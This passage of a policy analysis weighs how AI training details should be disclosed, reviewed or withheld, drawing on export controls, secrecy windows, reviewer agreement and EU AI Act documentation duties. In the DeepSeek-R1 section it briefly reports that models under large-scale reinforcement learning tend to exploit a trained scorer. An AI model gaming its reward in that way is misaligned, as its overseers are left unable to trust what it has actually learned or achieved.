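The dispute over Anthropic also supports this point. Tech Policy Press describes growing concern among officials that access to an advanced model may itself be a significant transfer of technology. If answering prompts can transfer technology, explaining how to build the model surely can. Such an explanation also fits the law much better, since a recipe is information for developing something and telling it to a person plainly releases it.

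The department also has a suitable procedure. Mayer Brown points out that once the bureau identifies the technical parameters that concern it, it could publish a control in a holding category of the list for items that have no permanent entry yet. The firm was discussing models, but officials could presumably use the same category for a defined training method. This would improve on sending letters to one company at a time, because all companies could read the rule.

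### The argument against

An entry needs a description that an engineer can apply. For carbon fibre, officials could specify a stiffness and a softening temperature. An entry for "methods that substantially reduce training compute" would have no equally clear measurement, because the saving depends on the size of the model, the data and the developer's previous method. The K2 Team's batch-size trials gave different results for training loss and held-out text, and officials would have to decide which to count.

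A control on know-how would also heavily burden researchers. Under the deemed-export rule, they would need a licence to explain a listed method to a foreign colleague in the next office. Rozenshtein warned that even a control on weights would make it very hard for American laboratories to use foreign talent, and might keep out the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. A control on know-how would be worse, because a company can give an engineer work that doesn't involve the weights file but can hardly employ one who isn't allowed to learn how training works.

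There is some evidence that the June order did wider harm. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while testing them. CEPA, a policy institute, argued that a measure meant to prevent cyberattacks had hurt the people who defend against them. Lawfare reports that the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released an open model the next day and marketed it as free of borders, and that the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model "without the risk of export controls". Both laboratories were partly taking advantage of a marketing opportunity, and nobody has shown that many customers switched. Still, these alternatives make it less likely that an American control on training methods would hold back the rest of the world, particularly when DeepSeek-AI publishes its own methods.

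The most serious problem with such an entry is that it would restrict only companies that keep their methods secret, because publication ends control. As with the intrusion-software proposal, a developer might find it easier to publish a method than to show it to the UK institute in confidence. An exemption like the one later made for vulnerability disclosure could cover approved evaluators.

To restrict publication itself, the bureau would have to add a third exception to the exclusion for published information, not just an entry on a list. The existing two exceptions, for encryption and gun files, concern files that do something when a computer runs them, whereas a paragraph explaining why a training run became unstable is ordinary scientific writing. Requiring a licence to publish it would raise the free-speech objections made in *Bernstein*, and the government would struggle to show that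 a method is extremely dangerous when its main effect is to make every kind of model cheaper to train.

Securing secrets is easier to justify than banning publication. A company can limit who sees a recipe, log access to its code and vet its staff without any new export rule, and the law already punishes theft of trade secrets. A narrow entry on an export-control list could add penalties for deliberately passing a named method to a foreign laboratory. Whether this would be worth the burden on foreign staff depends on how long a training method stays secret once several competing laboratories are looking for it.

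## How fast training knowledge spreads and how long reviews take

Reviewers can keep a training detail secret only if they reach a verdict before the detail gets out. Nobody keeps a public record of AI secrets and the dates they got out, so estimates of how long secrets last have to come from indirect evidence, such as how far some models trail others and how fast training gets cheaper.

### Five ways a detail gets out

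Training knowledge spreads fastest through publication. DeepSeek-AI described its two stability techniques in its report on DeepSeek-V4, so other developers could try them as soon as their engineers read it.

Staff who change employers take what they remember, including judgement that nobody wrote down. OpenAI publicly credits 21 "foundational contributors" and seven leaders for building o1, its first reasoning model. One of the 21, Ilya Sutskever, had left OpenAI and co-founded a competing laboratory before the company announced o1. That doesn't show that he or anyone else passed on a secret. When knowledge spreads through job moves, there is little public evidence of it, because neither the engineer nor the new employer has any reason to publicise it.

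Independent rediscovery happens because competing laboratories read the same papers and test similar ideas, as the students who replicated GPT-2 did.

Outsiders can also infer some details from a released model. Open weights reveal the architecture and parameter count, but not the learning-rate schedule or the failed runs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the same figure as the rule of thumb gives, and rates this estimate "likely". With a closed model, outsiders have to guess. Epoch AI rates its estimate for OpenAI's closed GPT-5 "speculative" and has none for many later closed models.

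The last route, distillation, transfers a model's abilities but not the method used to train it. A developer that trains on answers from a rival's model may match that model and still not know how the rival trained it.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The test was lenient, because an open model counted as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of random resamples of the benchmark scores. If an open model had to score higher outright, the gap would be six months.

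Epoch AI said the true gap may be longer because open-weight developers seem to tune their models harder for public benchmarks, and closed laboratories don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The gap measured on private benchmarks may be too high, though, because some hosting services run open models badly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier.

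The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability separately. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran each model ten times on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that attack as a model almost seven months older. AISI considered this weaker evidence because it had few such simulations and they had no active defenders. It also warned that the result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the big jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

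Later tests suggest that this jump is taking longer to match. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American evaluation in which Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of a six- to seven-month lag in hacking ability.

These figures measure the gap between one model's release and another's, and a particular training detail could stay secret for a shorter or longer time. It stays secret for less time when a rival learns the method quickly but needs months to assemble the data and chips to use it. It stays secret for longer when the rival catches up by distillation, by using more compute or by inventing a different method. OpenAI still hasn't published o1's training recipe, for example, even though open-weight models have since overtaken o1. Release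 dates are also an imprecise guide because secrecy starts when the first developer makes the finding, possibly long before release, and ends when someone else has it.

### How quickly training gets cheaper

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Two estimates from December 2025 disagree considerably about its speed. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, related a model's capability, C, to its training compute, F:

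C = k log F + b.

Here k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the training methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models within each family share a recipe and differ in size. The average was 0.168. They found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models, so

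exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

A given capability therefore needed about a sixth as much compute each year. The range was wide, from no improvement to a factor of 50, mainly because one Llama family gave a much lower value of k than the other two. Ho and colleagues left out models they knew to be distilled.

MIRI's governance team got higher figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each of several capability levels, the team found the models that had reached that level with the least compute so far and fitted a line to their compute over time. The median slope was a 16-fold fall in compute each year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. After considering other evidence, the team expected a 20-fold fall over the next year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

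| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for it to halve | Fall during a 90-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 1.6-fold |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 3.0 months | 2.0-fold |
| MIRI, overall expectation | 20-fold | 2.8 months | 2.1-fold |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 2.0 months | 2.7-fold |

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Ho and colleagues studied how much improved methods add at the frontier. MIRI asked how little compute a follower needs to reach a level others have already reached, so it included distilled models. MIRI's question is closer to the spread of knowledge, but its estimate doesn't separate methods that spread from abilities that developers copied by distillation.

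Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that MIRI's result depended largely on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. He withdrew that objection after leaving both out lowered the weighted average to 44-fold and didn't change the median. He still thought the figures were too high as a measure of catching up, because newer models are more likely to be tuned to benchmarks and because reasoning models shift some of the computation from training to use. But he agreed that the older estimate of a threefold yearly fall was too low.

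Neither estimate shows which knowledge made training more efficient. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gain may come from better data. If so, little of it would come from the optimiser settings and architectures that a reviewer might guard most closely.

Any rule based on compute also weakens as training needs less compute. The former export-control entry 4E091 set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and stayed on the list for 22 months. At the lowest rate in the table, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train at the start of that period would have taken about 3.7 × 10²⁴ by the end.

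### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) disclosed that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to use a chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering, and that the training used data efficiently. It also reported impressive scores in mathematics, programming and science. These disclosures showed only that the method works at scale.

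OpenAI withheld the training recipe for o1 and hid the model's full chain of thought from customers, although they paid for every token of it. The company's reasons for hiding the chain of thought included user experience and "competitive advantage", as quoted in Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

DeepSeek-AI released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025 (Live Science, *Chinese researchers just built an open-source rival to ChatGPT in 2 months*, 2025). That was 130 days after OpenAI announced o1. In DeepSeek-AI's own tests, R1 beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. A paper explaining the method came out the same month.

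The revised version of that paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains the method in enough detail to follow step by step. Training begins with the base version of DeepSeek-V3. For each question, the system generates 16 answers. A set of rules rewards an answer for being correct, which it can check against a known result or by running code, and for setting out the reasoning in the right format. The system then compares each answer's reward, rᵢ, with those of the whole group:

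Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group.

Suppose all 16 answers have the right format, and 4 are correct and earn one extra point. Each correct answer then gets a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely, and limits how much each step can change the model.

DeepSeek-AI first applied this method alone, without showing the model any human-written reasoning. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and the model's chains of thought grew much longer without anyone teaching it to write more. R1 itself needed further stages, partly because the first version mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. DeepSeek-AI also reported that it didn't use a trained model to score the reasoning tasks, because models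 in large-scale reinforcement learning tend to exploit such a scorer. A competitor could avoid some failed runs by reading that passage.

This was a rediscovery in the sense that DeepSeek-AI found a recipe for the same kind of ability, but outsiders can't tell whether it was OpenAI's recipe. Distillation may also have helped. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, claimed there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models, but he gave no details (Fortune, 2025). Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports DeepSeek's reply that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though its base model had probably absorbed AI-generated text from the web. Lewis Tunstall, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, couldn't rule out copying completely, but he thought replications by other laboratories showed the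 recipe was probably good enough to work without it. OpenAI also hid o1's reasoning, which makes direct copying of it less likely.

The 130 days are a rough guide at best. They exclude the time OpenAI had known the method before announcing it, so the full window would be longer. The announcement itself may also have shortened the gap by showing every competitor that this line of research worked. Nobody outside DeepSeek-AI knows how far its researchers had got by September 2024, but they already had a strong base model and a published reinforcement-learning algorithm.

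Parts of the training recipe were also published at different times. Scientific American reports that the peer-reviewed version, published on 17 September 2025, clarified technical details, described the kinds of training data and gave the cost of the reasoning stage as $294,000. Anything that first appeared there came out 370 days after OpenAI's announcement. The training data themselves remained unpublished.

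Other cases have taken longer. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open-weight developers needed more than a year to match GPT-4. One difference is that GPT-4's abilities came largely from an expensive pre-training run, whereas R1 added a cheap training stage to a model DeepSeek-AI had already built.

### Know-how that stays scarce

Keeping a run stable on a very large cluster is harder to learn from a paper, partly because of the hardware. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 1,000 chips would be interrupted about every two days, and one of 100,000 every half hour. A team can restart runs by hand on the small cluster, but on the large one it needs software that finds the fault, replaces the machine and resumes the run almost at once. It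 can't test that software properly without the machines.

The rest of the reason is tacit skill, which people acquire by practice and can't fully put into words. Anyone can copy DeepSeek-AI's published remedies for loss spikes, but not the skill of diagnosing them. Someone who has read about those spikes may still not know how to diagnose a different fault in a different design. The skill probably spreads mainly through hiring, since experienced staff can bring it with them, but they can't make much use of it unless their new employer has a large cluster.

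A developer can also lack compute or know-how without lacking both. Shah described Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 as models whose developers were widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of compute. Chinese developers have done nearly the opposite. By Epoch AI's figures, DeepSeek's main training runs grew from 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in December 2024 to 9.7 × 10²⁴ in April 2026, while the speculative figure for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵. If these figures are roughly right, DeepSeek stayed within months of the frontier without needing to manage a run as large as GPT-5's. The know-how for the largest runs could therefore have stayed inside a few American companies throughout, and the capability gap would not have shown this.

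A lack of compute also limits distillation as a substitute, because a developer has to generate or buy the larger model's answers and then train on them. For small models, though, distillation works well. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek got much better results from distilling R1 into smaller models than from applying reinforcement learning to them directly. A small group can therefore obtain a capable model without knowing how to build a large one, provided someone else has built one.

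### Review times

The speed of a framework depends on both how long it takes to decide a single case and how long officials take to change the rules when the field changes.

| Framework | Time for one decision | Time between changes to the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's typology | Up to the developer; perhaps an afternoon | The paper dates from 2011, and no institution maintains it |
| Life-sciences policy | 90 days at the independent body where practicable, or 30 if urgent | About two years, ten years and two years between the versions of 2012, 2014, 2024 and 2026 |
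| Export licence | A 90-day limit in the regulations, with some delays excluded | Officials amend the control list in parts, at irregular intervals |
| Intrusion-software entry | Depends on the licence or exception | Four years to the main correction, and more than eight to the American rule |
| Entry 4E091 for model weights | No decisions, because nobody enforced it | 22 months from creation to removal |
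| Letter to one company | Immediate effect; Anthropic's restrictions lasted 18 days | No general rule to revise |

The 90 days in export law are the maximum review time, not the typical one. Training know-how has no typical review time, because none of the eight sample details is on the control list and companies rarely have a reason to apply for a license. In the life sciences, the 90 days begin only after the investigator and the institution have written their assessment.

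A developer normally keeps a training detail secret while it waits for a review, so a 90-day review withholds the detail for 90 days whatever the verdict. With a secrecy window of T days and a review of R days, the verdict affects only the last T − R days. If a reviewer had received o1's recipe on the day of OpenAI's announcement, the verdict would have affected 40 of the 130 days, or 31 per cent. For the filtering rules, with the two-year window assumed in the earlier worked example, it would affect 640 of 730 days, or 88 per cent.

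Revising the rules is a bigger problem. The shortest interval between versions of the life-sciences policy is about two years, six times the average open-weight lag. Officials listing dangerous training methods in mid-2024 would have had no reason to include o1's style of reinforcement learning. By their next revision, that method would have been public for well over a year. Scientific American quotes the researcher Huan Sun as saying almost all reinforcement-learning work on language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way.

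The next table assumes a 90-day review that starts when the developer announces its model. The windows are inferences from the cases above, and only the window for the reinforcement-learning recipe is based on an example with a known date.

| Training detail | Likely secrecy window | Would the answer come in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | None for a rough figure if the size and token count are public | Too late for most open-weight models |
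| Architecture and parameter count | None with open weights; possibly years with closed ones | Too late for open weights |
| Optimiser settings and schedule | Weeks or months, since rivals run their own trials | Usually too late |
| Rules for filtering hazardous material | Unknown, but few rivals are trying to rediscover them | Probably in time |
| Reinforcement-learning recipe | About four months for an outline, longer for the rest | In time for part of the window |
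| Stability know-how | Long for tacit skill, short for a written technique | In time for the skill, too late for techniques already in print |
| Records of failed runs | Possibly indefinite | In time |
| Bare fact that a method works at scale | None, because the announcement gives it away | Too late |

An earlier review would help with the bare fact only if someone recognised its importance before the announcement. It would help less with optimiser settings, because a laboratory that waited three months for approval after every set of small trials, such as the K2 Team's trials of batch size, would train very little.

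### Whether a few months are worth having

People who favour withholding can reply that a secret doesn't have to last to be useful. AISI makes this argument about hacking ability. It treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar models without safeguards. The withholding formula also supports this reply, because a short window weakens the case for secrecy only where secrecy has drawbacks that don't depend on how long it lasts.

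The value of a delay depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 per cent of the software companies still at risk fix their products each month. After four months, 59 per cent (1 − 0.8⁴) will have done so. If hospitals manage only 3 per cent a month, because they can't easily take equipment out of service, just 11 per cent will be protected after the same period. These figures suggest that a four-month delay could be valuable for a browser but nearly useless for a hospital. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a similar contrast from a critic of open release, who observed that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

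A short delay is poorly suited to preserving a lasting national lead. It is more useful to defenders fixing a known weakness, who need it only once. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that AI advantages disappear within months, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. He uses this to argue against giving up safety rules for the sake of speed. It is also a reason to doubt that withholding training methods could preserve a lead for long, although a gap in test scores can't be converted precisely into months.

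AISI's argument is also about models, and it doesn't apply to every training detail. If a laboratory withholds a recipe for training a model to write exploits, it can warn software companies what to expect, and they can use the delay to look for the flaws themselves. Withholding a learning-rate schedule for four months doesn't help anyone fix flaws. It mainly keeps competitors slightly behind, which may be useful if the leading developer spends the time on safety work, but the earlier example of a close race assumed that work would take six months.

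## Comparing the verdicts and building a combined sorting

The table below compares the three sets of verdicts. The typology column lists the kinds of harm that apply to each detail. One life-sciences column is based on a list of dangerous capabilities, and the other is based on harmful outcomes, without a list. The last two columns show the export-control verdicts under the current list and under a hypothetical one in which the former entry for model weights also covered the know-how required to train them.

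| Training detail | Typology: kinds of harm | Life sciences: list | Life sciences: outcomes | Export control: now | Export control: with know-how entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | Competitiveness | No | Probably not | No | No |
| Architecture and parameter count | Competitiveness, development | No | Yes | No | Mostly no |
| Optimiser settings and schedule | Competitiveness, development | No | Yes | No | Only for very large runs |
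| Rules for filtering hazardous material | Enemy, development | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reinforcement-learning recipe | Competitiveness, enemy, development | If it trains a listed skill | Yes | Only for a special hacking tool | If it lets a run absorb far more compute |
| Stability know-how | Competitiveness, enemy | No | Yes | Only chip-design information | Yes |
| Records of failed runs | Competitiveness, embarrassment | If the runs involved a listed skill | If they point to a working method | No | If they help complete a very large run |
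| Bare fact that a method works at scale | Competitiveness, development | If it serves a listed skill | If it makes models more capable | No | Probably not |
| *For comparison: the weights* | Competitiveness, enemy, development, artificial intelligence | If the model has a listed capability | Yes | No | If closed, very large and not overtaken |

The frameworks agree most about total training compute, which they all treat as little more than a commercial secret. They also nearly agree that a reinforcement-learning recipe that teaches hacking is sensitive, but neither list would cover a recipe that uses mathematics problems. The agreement therefore depends on whether the recipe is tied to a particular harmful use, and has little to do with reinforcement learning.

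Filtering rules and stability know-how get opposite verdicts because the frameworks use different criteria. Bostrom classified ways of causing harm, so his labels depend on who might learn a detail and what they could do with it. A life-sciences reviewer judges a piece of research by its subject and likely results. An export lawyer checks whether the information is tied to a listed item. Filtering rules deal with a dangerous subject but don't help anyone complete a very large training run, while stability know-how helps with such a run but doesn't deal with a dangerous subject.

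Each verdict is correct under its own framework, so a developer has to resolve the conflict by deciding which considerations should govern disclosure.

### Scores on the five tests

In the next table, a framework scores 2 if it passes a test, 1 if it partly passes and 0 if it fails. The life-sciences column uses the list version. The outcome version would score 0 for separation because it covers nearly everything.

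| Test | Bostrom's typology | Life-sciences test | Export control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 2: a label for every detail | 2: a yes, a no or a condition for every detail | 1: "not listed" for nearly everything |
| Agreement | 1: clear labels, disputed boundaries | 1: clear list, disputed effects | 2: reviewers can check an entry's wording |
| Separation | 0: most details share labels | 1: picks out filtering rules and harmful skills | 0: treats nearly all eight alike |
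| Timeliness | 2: an afternoon's work | 1: up to 90 days for a review | 1: quick to apply, slow to revise |
| Authority | 0: none | 1: holders of federal grants | 2: private companies too, until they publish |

The individual scores are more helpful than the totals of 5, 6 and 6, because a framework that can't tell details apart is of little use however quickly it works. The typology is quick and complete but isn't binding. Export law is, though it currently covers almost nothing about training. The scores for agreement are the least certain because they are based on the wording of the rules, not on how reviewers behave.

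### Would independent reviewers agree?

Nobody appears to have published a study in which independent raters classified AI research or training details by hazard. The nearest evidence from machine learning comes from the NeurIPS conference, whose organisers sent each of 882 papers to two separate committees in 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the first set of committees flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the second flagged 22, with only three in common.

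The committees still gave the same answer for 843 papers, or 95.6 per cent, because they left most papers unflagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement, 0.9558, and pₑ is the rate expected by chance, 0.9503. Kappa is therefore about 0.11, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The flags covered ethical concerns in general, so a narrower question about hazards might produce better agreement.

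In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) asked 18 experienced reviewers to assess up to four student projects each, using questions adapted from the United States government's DURC guide. For two projects, the risk ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. On average, two experts who assessed the same project agreed on only 60 per cent of the possible safeguards.

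In one case, two of eight experts wanted to stop a project that used insects to spread protective viruses among crops. If those eight are typical, a random panel of five has about a 24 per cent chance, or (1 − 2/8)⁵, of including nobody who holds that view. The study may exaggerate disagreement, because the experts worked alone, couldn't question the researchers and saw mostly borderline projects. Greene and colleagues recommended forms on which reviewers must explain which harm they expect and how it would happen.

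Explicit criteria seem to help, although the comparison is loose. In *CyberDualEval* (2026), which measures the dual-use cyber risks of language models, pairs of annotators chose the same band 52.5 per cent of the time and came within one band 86.8 per cent of the time. Their average kappa, weighted to penalise large disagreements more, was 0.65. *SciHazard* (2026), which uses detailed criteria to rate the severity of scientific queries, reports 0.96 on the same kind of measure. But that figure measures agreement between a committee of language models and human experts, and a single query is easier to judge than a training recipe.

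### A combined procedure

The parts of the frameworks that worked can be put in an order that clears most details quickly. The reviewer first groups details that reveal one another, such as parameter count, token count and total compute. Each group then goes through four steps:

1. *Specificity.* The reviewer names a harmful use and explains how the detail helps with it, much as export law separates "required" technology from the rest. If the detail helps equally with every kind of model, the developer can publish it. A developer that prefers to keep it for commercial reasons should record that reason, and not call it a safety measure.
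2. *Counterfactual access.* The reviewer estimates how many likely misusers lack the detail and could use it if they had it.
3. *Secrecy window.* The reviewer compares the time for which the detail will probably stay secret with the time that a review takes and the time that defenders need.
4. *Need to know.* The reviewer lists the people who could reduce the harm or check the developer's work, and decides which version of the detail each of them needs.

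*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a way to record such decisions for safety research. A committee that includes an independent safety reviewer signs a form for each restriction. The form lists who could misuse the material and how, the likely harm, whether milder measures would work, the level of access, and a date or condition for reconsidering. The access levels are full publication, publication with redactions, controlled access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. A public log records that a restriction exists, and anyone who objects can get a second review by a committee with at least half new members.

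Navaie tested a scoring guide for research practices and reported a kappa of 0.79, but the test didn't cover judgements about hazards. The form is still useful for training details because it records a signed reason that somebody can later challenge.

A restriction also has to stay in force after the review ends. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) tracked 446 papers resubmitted elsewhere after reviewers at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, had raised ethical concerns. In 83 per cent of cases, the authors did not change the methods or procedures that the reviewers had questioned. Some had offered concessions while the reviewers could still change their scores, then dropped them after rejection. Nishi and colleagues suggested requiring authors to disclose earlier flags in confidence when they resubmit. The equivalent for training details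 is a record of earlier flags that stays with a detail when it moves from a conference paper to a company blog.

#### Three details with different results

| Step | Optimiser settings | Filtering rules for texts about pathogens | Recipe for training a model to write exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific harmful use | None that a reviewer could name | Restoring removed knowledge to an open-weight model | Breaking into computers |
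| Who would gain access | Few misusers, since capable rivals run their own trials | Attackers who lack an expert's list | Groups with an open-weight model and modest computing power |
| Likely secrecy window | Weeks or months | Unknown, but probably long | About four months for an outline, longer for the task environments |
| Who needs to know | Universities and small developers | Other developers and outside evaluators | Defenders, who need a warning but not the recipe |
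| Result | Publish | Report in confidence and publish a summary | Keep internal and report the resulting skill |

*Optimiser settings* leave the procedure at the first step. The remaining rows only confirm the result.

*Filtering rules* need two versions. In the public one, the developer can name the broad subjects it removed and report how the filtered model scored on tests of dangerous knowledge. The confidential one would contain the word lists, classifiers and cut-offs, which a biosecurity specialist needs to check the filter and another developer needs to copy it. The developer would reconsider the restriction after perhaps a year, or as soon as somebody publishes an equivalent list.

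The *exploit recipe* is more dangerous to share, and sharing it would benefit fewer people. Software companies need to know which flaws the model found and how skilled similar models may soon become, but not the rewards or the training environments. A government evaluator could test the model and read a summary of the method, and ask for more only if the results didn't make sense.

This case exposes a weakness in the public log. An entry reading "recipe for training exploit-writing models, withheld" would reveal that the recipe works, which is one of the eight details. The developer could use a broader description, or give the entry to an outside evaluator and publish it once the method is widely known. Either choice makes the decision to withhold harder for the public to check.

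### Disclosure by recipient under European law

The European Union already sorts technical information by recipient. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers can show compliance by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its *Model Documentation Form* marks each item as intended for the AI Office (the Commission's supervisor for these models), national authorities or downstream developers.

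| Recipient | What the developer supplies | When | Sample details affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | A summary of the training content | As a standing duty | None in full |
| Downstream developers | Architecture, parameter count, formats and licence; the type, origin and curation of the data | Without waiting for a request | Architecture and parameter count; filtering rules in outline |
| AI Office and national authorities | The training process, main design choices and computing resources, among other items | On request from the AI Office | Compute total; optimiser settings; reinforcement-learning recipe |

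The last column is an inference from the general wording. The EU AI Act's *Annex XII* (2024), which sets the minimum documentation for downstream developers, includes "curation methodologies" but no item on training methods. The Act's documentation for regulators also covers training techniques and the reasons for key design choices. Stability know-how and records of failed runs have no obvious place there, except where they explain a design choice.

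A company building a medical chatbot needs to know a model's limits and what kind of data it learned from, but not its learning rate. A regulator might need the exact compute total, because the Act imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The outside estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is just below that threshold, so only the developer's own figure could settle whether the model exceeds it. The developer could report that figure to a regulator without publishing it.

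The form also limits what regulators can collect. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, and national authorities must make their requests through the Office. This reduces the number of copies, but an official who doesn't know that a developer has changed its filtering rules may never ask for them. Steptoe (2024), a law firm, explains that developers of openly licensed models don't have to provide the documentation meant for downstream companies.

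The European categories depend on each recipient's job, not on how dangerous the item is. A developer that follows them literally might send a description of its hazard filter to every downstream customer. If it has 1,000 customers and each is 99.9 per cent likely to keep the description secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The combined procedure would give customers only a summary and share the filter's cut-offs only with people who can check them.

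#### The cost of sharing in confidence

Even a small group can leak. In the earlier worked example, complete secrecy for the filtering rules was worth $22 million over two years, while sharing them with other large developers was worth $15 million for each year that they stayed confidential. Suppose that the two years are an average, which corresponds to a leak rate of 0.5 a year, and that each of n recipients adds a rate of r. Sharing is then the better choice if

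15 ÷ (0.5 + n × r) > 22,

which means that n × r must be below about 0.18. With six recipients, each could add a leak rate of at most 3 per cent a year. Few developers could show that their partners are that reliable, although a developer that cares more about catching errors than this example assumes could accept a higher rate.

Confidential review also reaches fewer critics than publication. A vetted evaluator may lack the right expertise or hold back criticism to keep its access, and officials may not have time to read what they receive. Publishing the evaluator's conclusions would help outsiders judge the result, but they still couldn't repeat the work.

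### Publication by default and secrecy by default

Researchers supported both openness and review before the largest GPT-2 model was public. In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed people who had published at the NeurIPS or ICML conferences. Of the 524 respondents, 59 per cent agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review, defined as a serious discussion of the ethical implications of publishing, though only 20 per cent strongly agreed.

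The same survey asked what researchers must share every time. Support ranged from 84 per cent for a high-level description of the methods to 22 per cent for the trained model. It was also strong for detailed descriptions of methods, but weaker for code and training data. These answers fit the combined procedure fairly well, because it releases most methods and guards a few specific items. However, they reflect opinion in 2019, only 17 per cent of the researchers contacted took part, and academics were more likely to respond.

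NeurIPS tried a form of review the following year. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), 13 papers with good technical reviews went to ethics advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their impact statements or removed problematic data.

#### Why publication might be the default

Supporters of openness can argue that outsiders can see and respond when a developer publishes too much, but when it withholds too much, they can't tell whether it was cautious, wrong or protecting its market share. Many withheld details would also reach capable rivals within months. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers developed around half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips.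 Secrecy about such methods would mostly disadvantage people who can't afford even that much computing power or who lack the time to repeat the work.

Navaie accordingly treats release as the default for safety research and restriction as an exception that must be documented. In his pilot study, none of the ten alignment papers he examined cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is small and he was the only rater, but the finding suggests that publishing a result doesn't guarantee that anyone tests it.

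People who hold this view could accept the combined procedure as a way to handle exceptions. They would probably want every restriction to expire unless the committee renewed it, and would object to a committee that the developer controls. They would also press for the filtering rules to become public eventually, since other people rely on them as a safeguard.

#### Why secrecy might be the default

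The best argument for secrecy is that a developer can publish a secret later but can't withdraw a publication, so an uncertain reviewer should wait. Reviewing details one at a time also misses their combined effect. If twelve published improvements each cut the compute needed by 10 per cent, the total falls to 0.9¹², or 28 per cent of the original. Each improvement could pass the specificity step, yet together they would allow many more developers to train a powerful model.

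Small experiments may be cheap, but they don't show which ideas will work in a large run. Scher notes that many promising methods scale poorly and that finding the good ones takes much more computing power. Knowing only that a method works at scale could therefore save a rival more money than knowing the recipe, and the procedure would normally release the fact that it works.

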